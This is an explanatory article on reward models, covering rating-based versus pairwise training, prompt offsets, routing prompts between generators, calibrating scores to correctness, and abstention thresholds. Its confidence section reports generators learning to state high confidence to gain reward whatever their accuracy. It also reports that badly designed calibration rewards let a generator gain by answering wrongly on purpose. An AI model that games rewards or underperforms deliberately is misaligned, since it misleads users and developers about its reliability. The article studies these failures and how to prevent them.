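The correct averages improved selection by about 0.1 points at both sizes and in all five training runs. The versions with no target ranked responses within prompts slightly better but selected worse ones from the pool. Someone choosing between these models by within-prompt accuracy, which most benchmarks report, would therefore have picked the wrong one for this task.

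Another experiment trained models on response pairs from HelpSteer2 and tested them on HelpSteer. When selecting across many prompts, the 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on ratings chose responses with an average rating of 3.22, compared with 3.04 for a Bradley–Terry model trained on preferences between the same responses. When the models chose the best of four responses to one prompt, this advantage shrank from 0.18 points to 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero.

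Training larger models on ratings could still make their rankings less accurate, because ratings are coarser than comparisons. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having annotators both rate and compare the same responses. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Training only on ratings leaves out these preferences.

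In practice, the loss of detail did no visible harm. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on each kind of data and measured its accuracy on RewardBench:

| Training | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Bradley–Terry | 91.5% |
| Bradley–Terry, with more weight on strong preferences | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted Bradley–Terry | 93.7% |

After a final adjustment, NVIDIA released the last model as Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward. RewardBench only compares responses to the same prompt, so the table doesn't measure the models' offsets. Learning from ratings first gives the combined model a common scale, but nothing in the Bradley–Terry stage that follows requires the model to keep it. This is consistent with NVIDIA's warning against comparing this model's scores between prompts.

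### Labels from users' reactions

Collecting ratings is expensive, and users' reactions to chatbot answers are a cheaper source of labels for single responses. *WildReward* sorts the messages that follow an answer into four levels: explicit rejection (1), error correction (2), positive engagement (3) and explicit satisfaction (4). For a label y, the model learns the probability Pₖ that y is above k for each of k = 1, 2 and 3:

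$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{3}\Big[\mathbb{1}(y>k)\log P_k + \mathbb{1}(y \le k)\log(1-P_k)\Big], \qquad R = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{3} P_k$$

The score R is the expected label. For example, probabilities of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.10 give a score of 2.75. If 70% of answers to one kind of question earn a label above 2, the loss is lowest when P₂ averages 0.70 on those questions, so raising all their scores together would increase the loss. Each conversation supplies only one answer to its question, so the model has to infer the average level for that question from similar conversations.

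Users' reactions are an imperfect source of labels because they depend on the request as well as on the quality of the answer. A user may complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request. The researchers had an AI system find such complaints and corrected about 572 of roughly 186,000 labels. Without this correction, the smaller model's accuracy on tests where refusing was the right response fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. Clear praise is also rare. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% expressed no opinion of the answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Most of the positive labels therefore come from an AI system's judgement that a follow-up question shows engagement.

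*WildReward* reports that its scores separate well-received from badly received answers across conversations better than conventional reward models' scores do. The test labels come from the same kind of user feedback as the training data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found no such advantage on HelpSteer's independent ratings. The 8-billion-parameter version of WildReward selected responses with an average rating of 3.24, within the range of the six other reward models, and centering lowered that average by 0.17.

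### Comparisons between different prompts

Preference data can also determine the offsets between prompts if raters compare responses to different prompts. If every prompt had its own free offset, putting P prompts on one scale would take at least P − 1 of these comparisons, and errors would build up between prompts linked only by a long chain of comparisons. The data would still not determine a constant added to every score, but that constant never changes which responses are selected.

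*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* predicts that comparing responses to different prompts will produce more accurate labels, because those responses tend to differ more in quality. For example, suppose the quality of responses to one prompt has a standard deviation of 1, and raters choose the better response with probability σ(d), where d is the difference in quality. Raters are then right about 73% of the time on pairs from the same prompt. If the prompts' average qualities also have a standard deviation of 1, raters are right about 78% of the time on pairs from different prompts. (The paper's own figures are lower because they omit a factor of two in the variance of the difference.) The paper proves that mixing prompts raises accuracy or leaves it unchanged for a broad class of symmetric quality distributions, provided that raters' accuracy depends only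 on d.

In the paper's experiments, reward models trained on 40,000 comparisons of responses to different prompts were better at choosing the best of 500 responses than models trained on the same number of comparisons of responses to the same prompt. The benefit was largest when the two responses to each prompt were of similar quality. It mostly disappeared when the researchers paired the best and worst of ten responses, which differ enough for reliable labels.

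The experiments provide limited evidence about selection across prompts, for two reasons. The final test involved choosing among responses to the same prompt, where offsets cancel. Also, the raters were existing reward models, which can compare a poem with a tax calculation by comparing their scores. Those scores include the raters' own offsets, so a model that learns from them may reproduce the arbitrary levels it was supposed to remove. Human raters might find such comparisons harder, in which case the theoretical gain in accuracy might not appear.

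### Choosing a generator for each prompt

The average score that a generator's responses to a prompt would receive is also useful before it has written any. A developer with several generators could use it to send each prompt to the most suitable one. For a generator π, this expected reward is

$$\text{ER}_\pi(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)]$$

A generator's average score on a prompt includes the prompt's offset, so pairwise training does not determine it, but it is still fairly predictable. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) had each of five generators write 32 responses to every one of 4,000 prompts covering coding, maths, instruction following and general chat. They used half of the prompts to fit a linear formula that predicts a generator's average score from an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers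 that represents the prompt's text.

On the other half, with a reward model from OpenAssistant, the formula explained 46% to 59% of the variance in average scores, depending on the generator. Within a single category it explained less, 19% to 34% for maths and 39% to 49% for general chat. The researchers suggest that reward models end up scoring different prompts on one scale because their training data contain many prompts but few responses to each, or because some responses, such as refusals, get low scores whatever the prompt. They describe both explanations as speculation.

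Score levels can be predictable without being meaningful. If a reward model added 5 to every score for a French prompt, for no good reason, a formula that could detect French would predict the increase perfectly. So accurate predictions alone can't show that responses to one prompt are better than responses to another.

Choosing between generators avoids the problem, because the offset is the same for both. The linear formulas preserve this cancellation. If the developer fits them to two generators on the same prompts, the difference between their predictions is exactly what the method would predict from the differences in average score, which contain no offset. Hasanaliyev and colleagues also subtract a cost in proportion to the generator's size, and send each prompt to the generator with the highest value of

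$$\widehat{\text{ER}}_\pi(x) - \lambda \times \text{cost}(\pi)$$

If each generator's predicted score is reduced by λ = 0.01 for every billion parameters, a 70-billion-parameter generator is worth using over an 8-billion-parameter one when its score before the reduction is more than 0.62 higher. Doubling the scores would double the gap between them but leave this threshold unchanged, so prompts whose scores are widely spread will go to the larger generator more often, whether or not its answers to them are much better.

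This method outperformed sending every prompt in a category to the generator with the best average in that category. Adding a generator requires fitting only one more formula, with no comparisons against existing generators. The evaluation measured success using the same reward models' scores, so it did not test what users thought of the chosen responses.

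## Estimating the probability that an answer is correct

Preference data alone isn't enough to estimate the probability that an answer is correct. A developer also has to check a sample of answers for correctness and use the results to fit a function that converts reward scores to probabilities. Even then, the scores may predict correctness poorly.

### Why raters can prefer a wrong answer

Raters respond to tone, length and completeness as well as accuracy, and they can't penalize a mistake they don't notice. Suppose one answer is correct but terse, and another is polished but contains a mistake. Raters who notice the mistake always prefer the correct answer, and those who don't notice it prefer the polished one 80% of the time. If 30% of raters notice, the polished answer wins 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of comparisons, and a reward model that fits these votes perfectly scores it 0.24 higher than the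 correct one. The correct answer wins a majority only if more than 37.5% of raters notice the mistake. Collecting more votes from similar raters would only measure the 56% more precisely.

### A bias towards confident wording

Some generators include a confidence rating in their answers, such as "Confidence: 9". In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how these ratings affect reward scores. They took the response pairs in RewardBench, added an instruction asking for a confidence rating from 0 to 10, and attached a random rating to each response, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3).

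The table gives results for ArmoRM, an ordinary reward model, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a generator whose token probabilities define an implicit reward.

| Comparison | Outcome counted | ArmoRM | Tulu-2-DPO-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair, no confidence attached | chosen response scores higher | 92% | 75% |
| Chosen response with high or low confidence | high-confidence version scores higher | 97% | 60% |
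| Rejected response with high or low confidence | high-confidence version scores higher | 87% | 59% |
| Rejected response with high confidence, chosen response with low | rejected response scores higher | 59% | 36% |

Both models rewarded high confidence on rejected responses as well as on good ones, where doing so may be reasonable. With ArmoRM, adding a number at the end was enough to reverse most of the original rankings. RewardBench's rejected responses include unhelpful and unsafe ones as well as incorrect ones, so this is not purely a test of correctness. A generator trained with such scores can gain reward by claiming high confidence whether or not it is right. Leng and colleagues found that generators mostly stated high confidence after preference training but used more of the scale before it.

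They propose two changes to training with PPO. In PPO-M, they fine-tune the reward model on copies of each response with high (h) and low (l) confidence attached:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(y^+,h) - r(y^+,l)\big) - \log \sigma\big(r(y^-,l) - r(y^-,h)\big)$$

This training teaches the reward model to favour high confidence in chosen responses and low confidence in rejected ones. Another reward model favoured the high-confidence version of a rejected response 94% of the time before this training and 38% after it.

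PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores. It removes the stated confidence from the response, scores the rest, and compares this score r̂ with a running average m of recent scores. With the stated confidence s rescaled to between 0 and 1, the reward is

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - m)(s - 0.5)$$

If the running average is 2, a response that scores 3 gets a reward of 3.8 with a stated confidence of 0.9 and 2.2 with 0.1. A response that scores 1 gets 0.2 with a stated confidence of 0.9 and 1.8 with 0.1, so low confidence results in a higher reward.

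The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) of the stated confidence, and the accuracy, for Llama-3-8B when it reasoned step by step.

| Training | GSM8K (school maths): ECE | Accuracy | CommonsenseQA: ECE | Accuracy | TruthfulQA: ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.257 | 73.9% | 0.177 | 73.6% | 0.473 | 41.1% |
| PPO-M | 0.191 | 77.0% | 0.156 | 73.5% | 0.428 | 43.7% |
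| PPO-C | 0.155 | 76.4% | 0.117 | 71.9% | 0.329 | 46.8% |

With ordinary PPO, the ECE on GSM8K nearly equals the error rate of 0.261, as would happen if the generator gave almost every answer close to 100% confidence. The new methods had a lower ECE than ordinary PPO in 47 of 48 comparisons across two generators, two ways of prompting and six datasets.

The stated confidences still separated correct answers from incorrect ones poorly. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures this separation. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, counting ties as half, so 0.50 is no better than chance. On GSM8K, AUC rose from 0.52 to 0.55 with PPO-M and 0.56 with PPO-C. On CommonsenseQA and TruthfulQA, it fell with both methods. Much of the improvement in ECE may therefore come from lower confidence overall.

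Neither method uses correctness labels, which saves labelling work but limits what the stated number can mean. PPO-C compares scores from different prompts with one running average, so a high prompt offset makes every answer to that prompt look good. Its reward is also linear in the stated number s, so the generator gets the most reward by stating 0 or 10, even when it has a 70% chance of being right.

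With correctness labels, a developer can reward an honest 70%. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, study schemes that include this one for a stated confidence c:

$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} 1 - k(1-c)^2 & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ -kc^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

A generator that is right with probability p does best by stating a confidence of c = p, which earns p − kp(1 − p) on average. If k is too large, however, the generator can gain by failing on purpose. With k = 2, it earns an average of −0.12 on a question it can answer 30% of the time, but about 0 if it gives a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence near zero. Tan and colleagues prove that k must be at most 1 to prevent this, and report finding such behaviour on practical datasets under badly designed schemes.

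### How well reward scores separate right from wrong

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested reward models on answers that a program can check. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, includes 2,555 prompts, each with 32 responses from a single language model. They generally left out prompts where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were correct. From each remaining prompt they drew five pairs of one correct and one incorrect response, and counted how often a reward model favoured the correct one, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

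| Model | General knowledge | Maths | Graduate-level science | Coding | Precise instructions | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 77% | 79% | 59% | 68% | 62% | 69% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 62% | 68% | 55% | 74% | 62% | 64% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 70% | 65% | 57% | 49% | 63% | 61% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 67% | 73% | 55% | 44% | 64% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 (judge) | 81% | 86% | 63% | 54% | 58% | 68% |
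| NaiveVerbosityModel | 48% | 50% | 48% | 31% | 52% | 46% |

Two of these reward models did worse than guessing on code. The last row is a baseline that favours longer responses. It chose the correct program only 31% of the time, so a reward model that has learned to favour length would do badly on code.

The benchmark also has 16,038 pairs with human votes. Frick and colleagues trained nine generators, each with a different reward model. A reward model's accuracy on the human votes predicted users' opinions of the resulting generator better than its accuracy on correctness did. They explain that correctness and human preference "do not necessarily align".

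Reward models have improved since 2024. In the RewardBench 2 results that Malik and colleagues published in 2025, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B picked the one correct maths answer out of four 77.6% of the time. A model with Athene's 79% accuracy on maths pairs would pick the correct answer out of four about 49% of the time if its errors were independent. The two benchmarks use different questions, so the comparison is rough.

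A calibrated probability is less informative when the scores of correct and incorrect answers overlap more. Suppose half of all answers are correct, and the scores of correct and incorrect answers follow two equally wide bell curves. If the correct answer scores higher in 79% of pairs, the centres of the curves are 1.14 standard deviations apart, and an answer with the average score of a correct one has a 66% chance of being correct. At 59%, the highest accuracy any of these reward models reached on science, that chance is only 51%.

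High accuracy on this benchmark would not show that one threshold works for every prompt, because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. The benchmark's AUC has the same limitation. Frick and colleagues calculate it after rescaling each prompt's 32 scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Rescaling removes the offset and the spread, but a developer with a single response can't do it. The benchmark also leaves out prompts that a generator almost always or almost never gets right, where the general level of the scores could be most informative.

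### Fitting a conversion from score to correctness

A developer who needs correctness confidence can fit it as follows:

1. Collect prompts from the intended use, generate answers as the finished system would, and check whether each is correct.
2. Score the answers and fit a curve that predicts correctness from the score.
3. Compare the predicted probabilities with the observed frequencies on held-out prompts.
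4. Repeat the comparison for each subject that matters.

If a system uses best-of-n, the answers checked in the first step should be the winning ones. Best-of-n tends to select answers that the reward model overrates, so a winner with a score of 3 may be less likely to be correct than an ordinary answer with the same score.

The usual curve is Platt scaling, fitted by minimising the log loss on the labels:

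$$P(\text{correct} \mid r) = \sigma(a\,r + b)$$

Estimating the probability that one response is preferred to another requires only the temperature, because the offset cancels. Converting a single score to a probability also requires the intercept b, which sets the score at which an answer has a 50% chance of being correct. If the fit gives a = 1 and b = −1, that score is 1, and an answer that scores 2 has a predicted probability of σ(2 − 1) = 73%.

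Roitman recommends 50 to 200 new labels for refitting a model's probabilities in a new domain, citing earlier research in which 50 were enough to recover most of the calibration. That may be enough to estimate one or two numbers, but checking the result takes more labels. If 40 of 50 answers in a group are correct, the true rate could plausibly be from 69% to 91%, so testing five subjects separately would take several hundred labels.

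Suppose the developer fitted σ(r − 1) to algebra questions and then applies it to geometry, where the reward model's scores all run 2 points higher for answers that are equally likely to be correct. The right formula for geometry is σ(r − 3), so an answer that scores 2 has a σ(−1) = 27% chance of being correct, while the algebra formula gives 73%. A rule that accepts answers with a predicted probability of at least 70% would accept any answer that scores above about 1.85. At that score, only 24% of geometry answers are correct. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski saw a similar problem in practice, when most thresholds carried over from one dataset accepted far more responses than intended on another.

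Even with geometry questions added to the labeled data, a single curve can look calibrated when tested on all subjects together and still be wrong for each subject, as with preference probabilities. Fitting a separate intercept for each subject would correct this.

Offsets can also differ between prompts within a subject. As in selection across prompts, the developer can include both the centered score and the average score of the reference responses in the formula and fit their weights using the correctness labels.

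### Abstaining below a threshold

A system can abstain when an answer seems too likely to be wrong. Setting the threshold for abstaining by the error rate on a labelled sample is risky, because that rate may be low by chance. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, instead set it using an upper confidence bound on the error rate among accepted answers.

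The developer chooses a maximum error rate α, an acceptable chance δ that the guarantee fails, and a list of K candidate thresholds, all before looking at the labels. For each threshold, one counts the accepted answers n and the errors among them e, and computes the Clopper–Pearson bound:

$$B = \text{BetaInv}\big(1 - \delta/K;\; e+1,\; n-e\big)$$

BetaInv is the quantile function of the beta distribution, available in standard statistics software. The method selects the most permissive threshold with B ≤ α. If none qualifies, it reports that the target is unattainable.

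Suppose a threshold accepts 200 labelled answers, 10 of them (5%) wrong, and the developer wants an error rate of at most 10% with δ = 0.05. If this was the only candidate threshold, the upper bound on the error rate is 8.3% and the threshold passes. If it was one of ten candidates, each gets a tenth of δ, so the bound rises to 10.4% and the threshold fails. Strict targets need a lot of data. Certifying an error rate of 5% with a single threshold takes at least 59 accepted answers, even if all of them are correct.

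Dong and Shinnou prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, any threshold the method returns has a true error rate of at most α. They assume that the labelled answers and future ones are drawn independently from the same population. They require only that the developer fix the score in advance, so reward scores would qualify. Applying a single increasing curve to all the scores doesn't change which sets of answers the method can accept, but fitting an intercept for each subject does, because it reorders answers across subjects.

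The researchers tested the method with semantic entropy, which measures how much a generator's repeated answers differ in meaning. They drew ten answers to each question:

| Generator and dataset | Error rate without abstaining | Target | Questions answered | Error rate among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, CommonsenseQA | 21.2% | 10% | 76.6% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CommonsenseQA | 21.2% | 5% | 57.2% | 4.3% |
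| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 11.5% | 5% | 71.6% | 4.2% |

These averages over 100 random splits of the data support the method, but the experiments did not follow the theorem exactly. Dong and Shinnou tried every observed score as a threshold and used δ in place of δ/K. They justify this by fixed-sequence testing, which would stop at the first threshold that fails, but their published algorithm keeps searching and takes the last one that passes. In a few cases with a 5% target, most splits produced no threshold, and the average error rate in the rest was slightly above 5%. A developer who needs the guarantee should use the fixed list and the δ/K correction.

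The bound applies to the average error rate over all accepted answers. An error rate of 10% could combine 3% on three-quarters of them with 31% on the rest. If the second group grew to half of the accepted answers, the overall rate would rise to 17%. Certifying each subject separately protects against this, but each subject then needs enough labels of its own. The guarantee also depends on what counts as an error. On TriviaQA, an answer counted as correct if its similarity to a reference answer was at least 0.6, so the bound limits how often answers fail that test, which may differ from how often they are factually wrong.

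### Other sources of correctness confidence

A calibrated reward score may not be the best option. A developer with correctness labels can also train a verifier directly, using the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -z \log \sigma(r) - (1-z)\log\big(1 - \sigma(r)\big)$$

where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Like ratings, these labels constrain the offset, and σ(r) estimates the probability of being correct. Many verifiers learn instead from pairs of correct and incorrect answers with the Bradley–Terry loss. That leaves the offset free again, even though the labels record correctness.

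Process reward models score each step of a solution. Developers can train one by generating several continuations from a step and recording how many reach the correct answer. The step's score then estimates the chance that the generator used in training will reach the correct answer from that point, and a different generator may have a different chance. To score the whole solution, developers often multiply the step scores or take their geometric mean. If every step scores 0.95, the product is 0.60 for ten steps and 0.36 for twenty, while the geometric mean is 0.95 for both. For a given solution, at most one of the two methods can give the true probability, so developers also need to calibrate the combined score against checked answers.

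A third option is to use the generator's probability for its final answer. *Confidence as a Reward* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) averages the probabilities of the tokens in that answer and ignores those in the reasoning. The paper tests this on RewardMATH, a benchmark where a model has to pick the only correct one of ten solutions to a maths problem.

| Method | Correct solution picked |
|---|---|
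| Guessing | 10.0% |
| Final-answer probability, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.2% |
| Final-answer probability, Qwen2.5-72B | 38.5% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward (best trained reward model) | 37.3% |
| Final-answer probability, Qwen2.5-7B | 27.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 22.2% |
| ReasonEval-7B (best process reward model) | 20.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B asked whether the solution is correct | 16.6% |
| Verifier trained from Qwen2.5-7B | 6.8% |
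| Probability of the whole solution (perplexity), Qwen2.5-7B | 2.1% |

The final-answer probability ranked solutions well without extra training. Across eight generators, it worked better for those that were better at maths, with a correlation of 0.83. The trained verifier did worse than guessing, possibly because it had learned from Qwen2.5-7B's own correct and incorrect solutions, whereas RewardMATH's solutions came from 14 different models. Correctness labels alone therefore don't guarantee a useful verifier. When Du and colleagues used the same data to train the generator with direct preference optimization, picking by final-answer probability improved from 27.1% to 36.0%.

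This method suits only closed-ended tasks, which have a final answer that can be identified and checked objectively, unlike essays or advice. Even in maths, the probability the generator assigns to an answer depends on the reasoning before it, which may be wrong. If a solution contains an early mistake and then concludes that x must be 17, the generator may give "17" a probability near 1. Du and colleagues tested only how well the method ranks solutions, so the probabilities would still need calibration.

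The last alternative is agreement among samples. A developer generates several answers to the same question and uses the share that match as a measure of confidence. Free-form answers can be grouped by meaning, as semantic entropy does. When Du and colleagues drew 16 solutions to each problem in MATH500, a set of competition problems, the most common answer was correct 78.2% of the time. Picking the solution with the highest final-answer probability gave 72.2%, and weighting each solution's vote by that probability gave 79.2%. Agreement takes more compute because it requires many answers instead of one. It also fails when a generator repeats the same mistake, so 12 matching answers out of 16 don't imply a 75% chance of being correct.

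| Method | Correctness labels | Extra computation | Where it applies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated reward score | some, for calibration | one score | any task where people can check a sample | offsets, and raters' taste in style |
| Trained verifier | many, for training | one score | tasks and generators like those in training | may not transfer to others |
| Calibrated process reward model | many, for steps and final answers | a score for every step | reasoning in steps | depends on how step scores are combined |
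| Final-answer probability | some, for calibration | almost none for the generator's own answers | closed-ended tasks | stays high after faulty reasoning |
| Agreement among samples | some, for calibration | several more answers | answers that one can match or group by meaning | repeated mistakes |

Developers can compare these methods on their own task with one set of checked answers for calibration and another for testing. For each method, they can find a threshold that meets the same error bound and measure how many questions the system still answers.
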